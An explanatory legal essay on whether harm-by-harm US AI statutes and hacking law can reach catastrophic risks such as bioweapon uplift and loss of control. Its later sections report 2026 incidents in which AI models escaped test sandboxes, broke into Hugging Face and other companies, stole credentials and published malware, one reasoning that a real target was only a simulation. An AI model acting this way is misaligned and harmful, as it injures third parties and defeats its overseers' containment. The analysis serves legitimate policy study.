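# Whether laws written harm by harm can reach catastrophic AI risks that have no identifiable victims

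## Laws against particular harms and risks that have no victim yet

American states pass many laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and many of them respond to injuries that people can already identify. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research institute LawAI, reports that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The number of bills exceeded 1,500 in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. Engine counted close to 100 bills on chatbots alone, and at least a dozen of those became law, far more than in any other category. Over the same months, broad bills that would have covered every industry lost ground.

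A harm-specific statute addresses one named injury or abuse. Deepfake laws let prosecutors charge people who use AI to fake sexual images of a real person and publish them without that person's consent. Chatbot laws require companies that offer AI companions to take precautions for their users, especially minors and people who talk about suicide. Cases of both kinds usually have an identifiable victim, meaning a particular injured person who is known by name or able to come forward.

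Some of the risks that worry AI researchers most have no victims yet. As far as anyone knows, no chatbot's advice has started an epidemic, and no AI system that escaped its developer's control has killed anyone. People disagree about whether laws written harm by harm, and the lawsuits brought under them, can protect anyone from such events.

### Catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes mass casualties or damage in the billions, though each statute that uses the idea sets its own threshold. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, distinguishes these risks from crime, disinformation and attacks on critical systems, which already cause tangible harm. Catastrophic risks could have far wider consequences, but researchers poorly understand what would trigger them. Two of these risks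 dominate the debate.

One such risk is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. This would require systems able to undermine human control, a tendency in those systems to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others consider human extinction a plausible result. The report's judgement that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities relied on evidence from before December 2025. It was soon out of date, because in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into another company during testing. A wider definition, which is more useful for reading statutes, covers any AI system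 that acts outside what its developer or user intends and can stop, whether or not the loss is permanent.

The other is AI help with biological weapons. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much an AI model adds to a person's ability to do harm. To measure it, they give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. Since practising on real weapons might break the law or a treaty, the tasks are usually harmless stand-ins such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Early studies found little or no effect, but a later one found that a model without the usual safeguards helped substantially. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Sceptics reply that a novice would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and do difficult laboratory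 work.

That uncertainty puts legislators in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the damage may happen first.

### Some legal vocabulary

Law can act before a harm (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*). Driver licensing is ex ante, because the state tests drivers before they cause an accident, while a suit for damages after a crash is ex post. For AI, LawAI classes licensing and pre-release tests as ex ante, and orders to take content down as ex post. It adds that prevention matters most where the harm can't be undone. But prevention requires legislators to predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, they may easily ban too much.

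A statute is a rule that a legislature passes, such as a ban on selling alcohol to children. Tort law, which judges have developed over centuries of cases, lets injured people sue whoever injured them. For example, a customer who slips on a wet supermarket floor can sue the shop for negligence. To win, the customer must show that the shop owed a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. Without that duty the claim fails, however careless the shop was. Tort law works mainly after an injury (ex post), but it can also prevent injuries (ex ante), because a shop that fears a lawsuit has a reason to mop the floor.

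Criminal liability is to the state, and civil liability is usually to the injured party. If a drunk driver hits a cyclist, a prosecutor can seek a prison sentence and the cyclist can separately sue for the hospital bills. The two kinds of liability can also come from different statutes, as they do for sexual deepfakes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the federal act of that name made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of an identifiable person, with up to two years in prison where the victim is an adult. The victim's right to sue under federal law comes from a 2022 statute, and courts have not settled whether it covers AI-made images.

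The last and most important term here is "trigger", the fact that must exist before a legal duty, penalty or claim applies. The trigger for the supermarket customer's claim is the fall, and a wet floor alone gives nobody a claim. The trigger for a speeding fine is driving over the limit, so a driver who speeds on an empty road owes the fine even if nobody was in danger.

A law can be very specific and still need no victim. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is among the narrowest AI statutes, since it covers companion chatbots and deals largely with suicide and self-harm. It bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide-related content, and this duty applies even if the chatbot has never hurt anyone. The statute also lets individuals sue, but only if they have been injured. Whether a law needs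 a victim therefore depends on what triggers it, not on how narrowly it defines the harm, and confusing the two makes the sceptical argument look stronger than it is.

### The sceptical argument

The sceptics' conclusion is that laws written harm by harm cannot protect anyone from catastrophic AI risk, and that passing more of them makes things worse. The argument has five premises:

1. Harm-specific statutes apply only when a defined injury or wrongful act has occurred.
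2. They need a human wrongdoer.
3. Lawsuits cannot fill the gap, because they need an injured plaintiff.
4. Without victims there is no political force to pass a law.
5. Each narrow law makes a frontier law less likely.

Here, a frontier law is a law that regulates frontier models (the most capable AI models) and the frontier developers that train them. Statutes identify the models by the computing power used in training and often single out the biggest developers by revenue.

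The deepfake crime fits the first two premises well. A person must knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, a picture of an identifiable individual. The prosecutor need not prove that this individual suffered, because intent to harm an adult or humiliate a minor is enough. But if software acts without anyone's instruction, or if the picture shows no identifiable individual, the prosecutor cannot charge anyone under the act.

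The claim about lawsuits is an old one in the economics of law. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Two of these weigh against relying on liability for an engineered epidemic. No company could pay for a million deaths, so beyond a certain size the threat of damages stops growing with the danger. And nobody will sue a developer if the outbreak can't be traced to its model. Knowledge may favor liability, since AI developers usually understand their models better than officials do.

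The sceptics can support their political premise with Wiener's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), which traces the neglect of rare catastrophes to a few mechanisms. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and they have none for these catastrophes. Their concern also does not grow in proportion to the number of deaths. Punishment after the fact deters too little, plausibly because a large enough disaster could ruin the culprit or the courts. CSER, a Cambridge research centre, argues on its page of the same title that the best reason to act early is that nobody can learn from experience with such events, and that uncertainty alone is a weaker reason.

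Legislators seem to think of harm in terms of individuals. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by state legislative committees, found that the committees framed AI harms as individual and not systemic. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) has urged policymakers to address both present harms and "black swans", and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of the harm that can come from neglecting rare catastrophes. Neither work proves that a law against a harm that has no victim yet cannot pass, but they make it plausible that such a law starts at a disadvantage.

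The premise about crowding out is the most speculative of the five. Legislatures have limited time, and a legislator who has voted for a chatbot bill can tell voters that the AI problem is under control. Crowding out could also happen through preemption, in which Congress displaces state law. Engine reports that the White House's March 2026 proposals for a federal framework mixed AI policy with children's online safety. Congress could conceivably strike a bargain that protects children from chatbots and in return overrides the states' frontier laws, but this has not happened.

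The two political premises are also hard to hold together. If no law can pass without victims, a frontier law never had much of a chance, so narrow laws cannot have taken that chance away. A sceptic who accepts both premises has to hold that a frontier law is possible but fragile, which is a more moderate position than the list suggests.

### The opposing view

Defenders of narrow laws argue that a legislature can name a catastrophic harm as precisely as it names a faked nude photograph. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), for example, covers both expert-level help with biological weapons and AI systems that evade control. On this view, harm-by-harm lawmaking falls short only because legislators have not yet addressed every harm. LawAI similarly argues that states will probably need many AI bills, because a law against biased decisions and a law against catastrophic risk have almost nothing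 in common beyond being called AI laws.

Courts can also extend duties. If a judge holds that a chatbot company owed a duty of care to a teenager who died, the decision affects other AI companies too, and lawyers will cite it in later cases about quite different injuries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives a reason to want this flexibility. It argues that even sophisticated lists of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once people use a system, so the law must be able to respond afterwards as well as prevent harm in advance. That is a good argument for keeping lawsuits available, but a much weaker one for relying on them where a single event could kill thousands of people.

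Passing narrow laws might also make the next bill politically easier. Legislators who have worked on a chatbot bill have already argued over how to define an AI system, their staff know the companies, and parents' groups and AI safety groups have met in the same committee rooms. In 2026 Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier law, in the same season that produced the dozen chatbot laws, so narrow laws and frontier laws can pass at the same time. Engine notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law after opposing similar efforts. It is harder to say whether the narrow laws helped, because California, New York and Illinois might have acted anyway.

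### Three scenarios

The same three cases serve as a test for every kind of law discussed below.

**Scenario A.** An AI model gives serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. It explains steps that this person could not have worked out alone and corrects mistakes in the laboratory work. No attack has taken place and nobody is ill, so there is no victim yet. The company that runs the model may be the only party that knows about this person.

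**Scenario B.** An AI system breaks into other firms' computers without anyone directing it to, and injures no one. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports the closest real case, a break-in at Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. The firms in this scenario have lost time and perhaps data, so they could complain. But nobody intended the break-in, and most criminal laws on hacking require intent.

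**Scenario C.** An AI system outside its developer's control contributes to many deaths. The victims' families can sue. To recover damages, they would still have to show that the developer owed the victims a duty of care and that the system's actions caused the deaths, and the company would need enough money left to pay them.

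## What sets a statute in motion: injury, act, purpose or risk

The sceptics' first premise is that a harm-specific statute applies only after a defined injury or wrongful act has occurred. If that were true, every such statute would apply too late to prevent an engineered epidemic. Whether it is true depends on what triggers the statute, and legislators can choose an injury, an act, a purpose or a risk.

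### Four kinds of trigger

A completed injury is the most demanding trigger. Vehicular homicide, for example, requires a death, so a driver who speeds through a red light and narrowly misses a pedestrian has not committed it.

A statute can prohibit an act whether or not it injures anyone. Running a red light or speeding is an offence in itself, so the court only has to establish that the driver did it.

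A prohibited purpose can make an innocent-looking act illegal. In many states it is a crime to carry lock picks intending to burgle a house, though a locksmith can legally carry the same tools. A law triggered by purpose can apply before the burglar has touched a door, but the prosecutor has to prove that intent.

Creating a risk can also trigger a statute. The law then applies because someone has made a harm too likely, even if the harm never happens and nobody wanted it.

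One statute can use several of these triggers, with one for a duty, another for a penalty sought by a prosecutor and a third for a private lawsuit.

### Risk as a trigger in ordinary law

American law has punished risk for a long time. In almost every state, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more commits an offence, even if they get home safely. Strictly speaking this bans an act, but legislators banned it because of the risk, which they assessed once for all drivers when they chose the number. Reckless endangerment, a crime in many states, leaves that assessment to the court. Someone who fires a rifle into an occupied house and hits nobody can go to prison, because the shot put the people inside in danger of death and the shooter knew it.

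Environmental law is a closer parallel to AI because it deals with dangers to whole populations in which nobody can say in advance who will fall ill. In the 1970s several federal statutes let the government act against pollution that would "endanger" public health, and the courts had to decide how much proof that word required.

In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), an iron ore company was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, which supplied Duluth's drinking water. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos. Doctors knew that workers who breathed asbestos got cancer, but nobody could show that drinking the fibres had made anyone in Duluth ill. The appeals court did not find that harm was more likely than not, but it still held that the company was endangering public health and that the government could make it stop. The uncertainty affected only the remedy. The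 trial judge had ordered the plant to close at once, but the appeals court gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste onto land.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a maker of lead additives for gasoline challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order that refiners use less lead, arguing that the agency first needed proof of actual harm. The appeals court in Washington disagreed, five votes to four. It read "endanger" in the Clean Air Act to mean something less than actual harm, and it required a lower probability for more severe harms, so a small chance of a terrible outcome can count as a danger just as a large chance of a minor one can. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of an event that kills a million people, for instance, has an expected toll of 100 deaths. The following year Congress wrote this precautionary reading into the Act, which now covers pollution that "may reasonably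 be anticipated to endanger" the public.

That reasoning fits catastrophic AI risk well on paper, but it has limits. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a stricter workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, and the leading opinion faulted the government for not first finding that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. In Duluth, officials could measure the dose because people were already drinking the fibres, but nobody can measure the public's exposure to an AI system that might one day escape. A legislature that simply banned AI that "endangers" the public would leave judges to settle a scientific dispute that experts have not. It could avoid this by using something observable to stand in for the risk, as drunk-driving laws do, such as the computing power used in training.

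### An image, a request and a deadline

AI statutes use all four triggers, often in combination. The crime in the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* starts with an act, publishing a sexual fake that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a genuine picture, and similar rules cover genuine photographs. If the person in the picture is an adult, the prosecutor must also show that the publisher intended to cause harm or that the publication did cause harm, whether psychological, financial or reputational. If the person is a minor, the prosecutor must also show a purpose, such as humiliating the child or arousing someone sexually. Threatening to publish is also a crime if the purpose is to intimidate, extort or distress the victim, so a prosecutor can act before any picture has appeared.

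The act also puts duties on websites and apps that host their users' posts. These duties took effect on May 19, 2026, a year after the president signed the act, as The National Law Review (2026) reported. Each platform must have a process through which the person in the picture, or an authorised representative, can request its removal. The request must be signed, identify the picture and state a good-faith belief that its publication was not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to take the picture down and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The duty applies regardless of who published the picture, so it would apply even if an AI system had posted it without anyone's instruction.

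The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces these platform duties, and a platform that violates them faces the same penalties as a company that breaks the FTC's rules on unfair or deceptive practices. The act gives victims no new right to sue people who make or share such pictures, although LawAI's primer says it does. WSGR Data Advisor's *The Take It Down Act Goes Up to President Trump's Desk* (2025) noted that the bill created no private right of action.

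Even this act, which comes closest to the sceptics' description, has a part that requires no injury. A platform with no removal process breaks the law even if no user has ever asked for a removal. The 48-hour deadline, however, applies only after an identifiable person discovers the picture and complains. That works tolerably well for pictures, because they do much of their damage by staying online and the platform can take them down. It would work badly for dangerous knowledge, because deleting a chatbot's explanation of how to culture a pathogen does not make the reader forget it. LawAI argues more generally that when harm moves fast, a remedy after the fact may come too late.

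### Duties that apply before anyone dies

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Operating one triggers the law, so operators owe its duties from the first day. They must have a suicide-prevention protocol, publish it, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. From July 2027, they must also report the number of these referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, without any information that identifies users.

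The right to sue, by contrast, depends on an injury, and an injured person can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The statute names no public enforcer. A company that has no protocol but has injured no one is therefore breaking the law, yet nothing in SB 243 itself lets anyone take it to court. Public prosecutors could probably use California's general unfair competition statute, which covers business practices that violate other laws. Still, the sceptics' best evidence from SB 243 is that its text provides a remedy only after an injury, even though the duty applies earlier.

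The legislature closed much of that gap in September 2026 with SB 1119. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the bill. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that SB 1119 replaces SB 243's special rules for minors from January 2027 and that most of the new duties start that July.

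SB 1119 explicitly uses risk as a trigger and does not require an injury first. Under the full text, on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that allows child users must assess a new or substantially modified chatbot for each type of harm the law lists before releasing it. The operator must then reasonably mitigate any "child safety risk" it finds, defined as "a reasonably foreseeable risk of a covered harm to a child". Larger operators must also pay for independent audits every two years, the first by January 2029 or, for a later chatbot, before its release.

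Prosecutors can enforce these duties without an injured plaintiff. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and the attorney general can ask a court to order the company to comply. The law does not define "affected", so a company that skipped its risk assessment could argue that the omission affected nobody. A prosecutor would presumably answer that it affected every child who used the chatbot. A child, however, can sue only after suffering "actual harm", and only over certain duties, which include the crisis protocol and the default time limits but not the risk assessment.

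This mixture is less unusual than it seems. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), only SB 1119 among the bills it reviewed from that session gave injured people a new right to sue. The others left enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general. If AI statutes were typically meant to compensate victims, most of these bills would have created such a right. Another bill to amend SB 243, SB 300, stalled when legislators moved it to the inactive file in August (CalMatters, *SB 300*, 2026).

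Congress had not enacted a chatbot statute by the autumn of 2026. The nearest candidate was the GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously in April, making it available for consideration by the full Senate (Duball, *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*). *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, describes a ban on AI companions for minors and criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to commit self-harm or violence. Like California's duties, the ban on companions would apply even to a company whose product had never hurt a child.

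### Bans that depend on the developer's intent

Texas chose purpose as the main trigger in its *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149), which took effect in January 2026. The act forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to commit self-harm, harm someone else or engage in criminal activity. Most of its other bans on private companies also depend on intent. A company may not build a system intending to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results do not by themselves prove that intent. A company also may not distribute a system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes.

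The law firm Baker Botts, in *Texas Enacts Responsible AI Governance Act*, recounts that the original Texas proposal would have imposed sweeping requirements in the style of the European Union's AI Act, and that legislators replaced them with liability based on intent. Some wording in the final law, HB 149, looks like a remnant of the earlier bill. Its stated aims include protecting people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks", and it presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter". But none of its bans on developers depends on care, so a careless developer that means no harm does not violate them.

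The law does not require a victim, and the attorney general would not have to show that the system had persuaded anyone to do anything. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, though state agencies can add sanctions against people they license. Private people cannot sue, but a consumer complaint can start an investigation. The company then gets 60 days to fix the problem. A violation it cannot fix carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

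But HB 149 has several exemptions that matter for dangerous AI systems. A company is not liable when another person uses its system in a forbidden way. Nor is it liable for violations it discovers through its own testing, which rewards testing without requiring it. And the attorney general cannot collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, even though the bans also cover development.

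### The three scenarios under the three laws

The table applies each law to the three scenarios from the previous section. SB 243 appears with SB 1119, although most of the new duties don't start until July 2027.

| Law | A: help with a bioweapon, no attack | B: undirected break-in, no injuries | C: many deaths, system out of control | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | "intimate visual depiction" |
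| SB 243 with SB 1119 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies only if a companion chatbot caused the deaths, through suicide or harm to child users | "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content"; "covered harm to a child" |
| Texas HB 149 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" |

The California laws come close to covering Scenario A. The definition of a companion chatbot is broad, and Eichen and Leong expect it to capture some general-purpose chatbots, so the company may well be an operator with duties under SB 243, but those duties do not concern pathogens. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to cause physical harm to others. The company might breach that requirement if the would-be weapon maker were 17 and the chatbot urged them on, but probably not if the chatbot corrected their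 laboratory technique without encouraging them.

In Scenario B, both California and Texas define artificial intelligence broadly enough to include an autonomous system that acts on other computers. The difficulty is in the operative sections, which deal with companion chatbots or depend on what a developer intended. Texas would also struggle to collect a penalty in a case like OpenAI's, where the break-in happened during testing, if the company had not yet deployed the models.

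Scenario C is the most revealing because it has many identifiable victims, with families who could come forward. Even so, the federal act and the Texas law do not apply, and the California laws apply only to an odd version of the scenario in which the catastrophe consists of companion chatbots driving people to suicide or harming children. The lack of an injury therefore does not explain why these laws fail to cover catastrophic risk.

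The federal and Californian laws are therefore limited by their subject matter, not their timing. SB 243 already imposes duties before any harm occurs, and SB 1119 adds a risk assessment before release, a duty to mitigate and an outside audit. To provide the same protection against biological weapons, a legislator could keep that structure and replace "a covered harm to a child" with "serious help in making a biological weapon". SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, does something broadly similar. Texas's HB 149 is different. Its ban on encouraging crime is broad enough in subject to cover a chatbot built to recruit terrorists, but its intent requirement keeps it from reaching the three scenarios.

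The premise covers wrongful acts as well as injuries, and running a chatbot without a suicide protocol is a wrongful act. But releasing a frontier model without a safety plan can be a wrongful act in the same sense, so a law against catastrophic risk would also satisfy the premise, which makes it useless to a sceptic of such laws. If "wrongful act" instead means an act that has already hurt someone, SB 243 is a counterexample.

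### Where loss of control would fit

So far the remedy seems to be adding the missing subjects to the list. That is plausible for biological weapons, because the harm is easy to name. Loss of control is a harder case, and LawAI's primer helps show why.

The primer sorts AI harms into six categories: misinformation, bias in automated decisions, privacy and surveillance, economic harm from automation, security threats, and psychological harm. SB 243 falls under psychological harm, while biological weapons and SB 53 fall under security threats. None of the six headings names loss of control, although the abstract mentions "rogue AI systems" among the subjects of recent bills, and the primer presents its categories as illustrative, not comprehensive. Loss of control would fit best under security threats, but the primer's discussion there is mostly about people who use AI to attack others or who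 attack AI systems, and Scenario B involves no such person.

The six categories describe kinds of damage, whereas loss of control is a way damage comes about and could lead to almost any of them. A system that escaped its developer might steal private records, shut down a hospital's computers, spread false reports or do something nobody has thought to list. A legislator could write a good statute for each harm and never address the developer's inability to switch the system off. This problem already appears in state law. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes lawmakers identifying areas where AI can cause real-world harm and putting guardrails around each. It warns that systems which plan and carry out tasks independently raise questions that many current laws "don't fully address".

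One of the primer's two main principles is that policy works better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For loss of control, they can identify the actor, usually the developer, but not the harm. They may still be able to write a workable law, because drunk-driving laws do not specify a harm either. Those laws apply regardless of what the driver might have hit, and specify a condition of the driver that police can measure at the roadside. A statute on loss of control would similarly have to specify a condition of the AI system, such as having evaded its developer's monitoring or copied itself to computers where it has no permission to run.

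## Human intent and AI systems that act on their own

The sceptics' second premise is that harm-specific statutes need a human wrongdoer. Only hypothetical examples were available to test this until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers with nobody directing them. If a person had done this, it would almost certainly have been a federal crime.

### The break-ins of 2026

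OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, scores a model on turning known software flaws into working attacks. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting such attacks, to learn the most they could do. It ran the test in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

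According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models reached the internet on July 8 and broke into the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users between July 11 and 13. They ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets. They also copied credentials, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, Hugging Face described a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and said it had gone to law enforcement, although it did not know whose AI system had attacked it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only on July 20 and told the public the next day. Many of the experts Bailey consulted for *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026) had suspected a foreign government. Bailey adds that no state's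 frontier law would have required OpenAI to report the incident.

The news prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the company found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. In the worst, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers, one of them at a security firm, and then used that firm's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased model broke into a third company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

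Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a configuration error that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either. Meta has disclosed a similar case, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

### The guilty mind and the hacking statute

Most crimes require both a prohibited act and a mental state, called *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"). Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella, thinking it is their own, is not guilty of theft because they did not intend to steal.

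The law grades these mental states. A driver who steers at a cyclist acts intentionally. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend, aware that someone may be coming, is reckless, and one who should have noticed the bend but didn't is negligent. Many federal criminal statutes use the word "knowingly", which, as Just Security explains, means the defendant was aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, even if they didn't know it was illegal.

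The main federal law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014) describes it as filling cracks and gaps in other laws, and it consists of separate offences with different wording. These are the ones that might fit a break-in like the one at Hugging Face:

| Offence | What the person does | Mental state |
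|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Enters a computer without authorization and obtains information | Intentional access |
| (a)(4) | Enters a computer to further a fraud and obtains something of value | Knowing access and intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sends a program or command that damages a computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Enters a computer without authorization and damages it | Intentional access and reckless damage |
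| (a)(5)(C) | Enters a computer without authorization and causes damage and loss | Intentional access; none stated for the damage |

Every offense in the table requires the defendant to have entered the computer or sent the damaging code intentionally or knowingly. Recklessness matters only for what happens after an intentional entry. None of them covers a person who carelessly lets a program get into somebody else's computer.

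Yet the Act does not require an injured person. Obtaining information is enough under (a)(2), and causing "a threat to public health or safety" can raise the sentence under (a)(5) even if nobody falls ill. The difficulty with the undirected break-in in Scenario B is therefore the defendant's state of mind.

### The model, the engineer and the company

A court might find the guilty mind in the model itself. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* finds that the models' conduct fits the elements of the offence, because the models deliberately got into Hugging Face's servers without permission, using stolen credentials. It cites Daniel Gervais and John Nay's paper *The Phantom Agent*, which argues that the law should understand intent functionally, not metaphysically. A court could then judge intent by what the model was working towards, without deciding whether the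 model has an inner life.

Anthropic's cases show how awkward this test would be to apply. Mythos 5's written reasoning recognised that publishing the malicious software would be a real attack if the internet was real, but concluded that it was in a simulation. A person with the same mistaken belief would have a good defence, like someone who takes the wrong umbrella by mistake. Opus 4.7 has a weaker excuse, since in all four of its runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on, though in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. A court that found a model guilty also couldn't usefully punish it, because the Act's penalties are fines, prison and forfeiture, and a model has no money or liberty to lose.

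The engineers can be punished, but their intent is hard to find. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objects to blaming the AI, because people decided to switch off the safeguards. His point is correct and important, but switching off a safeguard for a test in an isolated environment is not the same as deciding to enter Hugging Face's computers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American, in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task.

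The remaining possible defendant is the company. Corporations can commit crimes through their employees, but Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out that corporate guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. If no employee intended the break-in, there is no intent to attribute to the company. Courts have sometimes made knowledge easier to prove. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let the jury combine what different bank employees knew. But combining employees' knowledge does not establish an intent that none of them had.

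### Whether the Act can stretch

Lawyers disagree about how much it matters that an AI system acted on its own. In *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird says that if a user tells an agent to break in, the agent is a tool and the user is liable. If the instructions were vague, a court might consider whether the break-in was a foreseeable result. If neither the developer nor the user could have anticipated it, criminal intent becomes much harder to prove. The firm adds that this assumes there were no similar incidents beforehand, and that evidence of ignored warnings could change the analysis.

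OpenAI had received warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. According to its technical report, agents in training had gained internet access without permission by May 26, and an internal team saw some of this at about the same time. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took control of an internal server. An alarm the next day led staff to that run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5 and resumed the hacking tests on July 7, after fixing the weaknesses it had found. On July 8, the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face reached the internet through a different weakness. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

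The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* adds that the paper introducing ExploitGym, which had co-authors from OpenAI, recorded similar behaviour in May. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, solved 210 tasks, but 90 didn't count because the model had used a different flaw from the one assigned. This is weaker evidence than the blog post suggests, because a model can use an unexpected flaw without leaving the test.

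These facts make recklessness more plausible and might support a negligence claim, but they do little to show intent. Commentators in July disagreed even about recklessness. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American that letting the agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless", while Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called the test "totally normal". An article in Above the Law argued that there was no criminal recklessness, since removing safeguards is standard practice for such tests. But all of these comments came before OpenAI published the history of earlier escapes.

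*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) makes the best case for applying the Act. It argues that a company may be reckless under (a)(5)(B) if it disables the safeguards on a very capable model and runs it with some connection to outside networks. The paper relies partly on the case of Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student who in 1988 released a program designed to spread across the early internet. The program copied itself much faster than Morris had planned and crashed computers at universities and military sites. Morris said the damage was an accident, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991.

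Morris's conviction helps prosecutors less than it seems to. The court held that Morris had to intend the access but not the damage, and he had written the program to get into computers it had no permission to use. OpenAI, by contrast, built a test that was supposed to keep its models contained. The same difference weakens the other case that Cohen and colleagues cite, *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court let a claim go ahead over a software update that allegedly damaged a car. Porsche may not have wanted the damage, but it sent the update on purpose. Both cases support liability for unintended damage after intended access, but neither concerns unintended access.

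Wilful blindness might fill the gap. A person who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs, and refuses to open it in order to deny knowing, counts as knowing. The Supreme Court's leading decision, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), requires the defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness. The doctrine would suit a company that stopped monitoring its agents because it feared what it would see. But OpenAI's staff investigated the June alarm, and their mistake looks more like poor judgement than wilful blindness.

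Each incident will nonetheless make the next one easier to foresee. By October 2026, ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) listed an attempted hack of an Education Department website by agents that appeared to come from OpenAI, and a false tip about an unsolved murder that a Claude model submitted to a Philadelphia police website. A developer that now repeats the same kind of test with the same weak containment could hardly call the result a surprise. At some point, running a system that one knows will break into other people's computers becomes indistinguishable from breaking in. But knowing only that a system might escape falls far short of that, and most of the dangerous cases will involve only this weaker knowledge.

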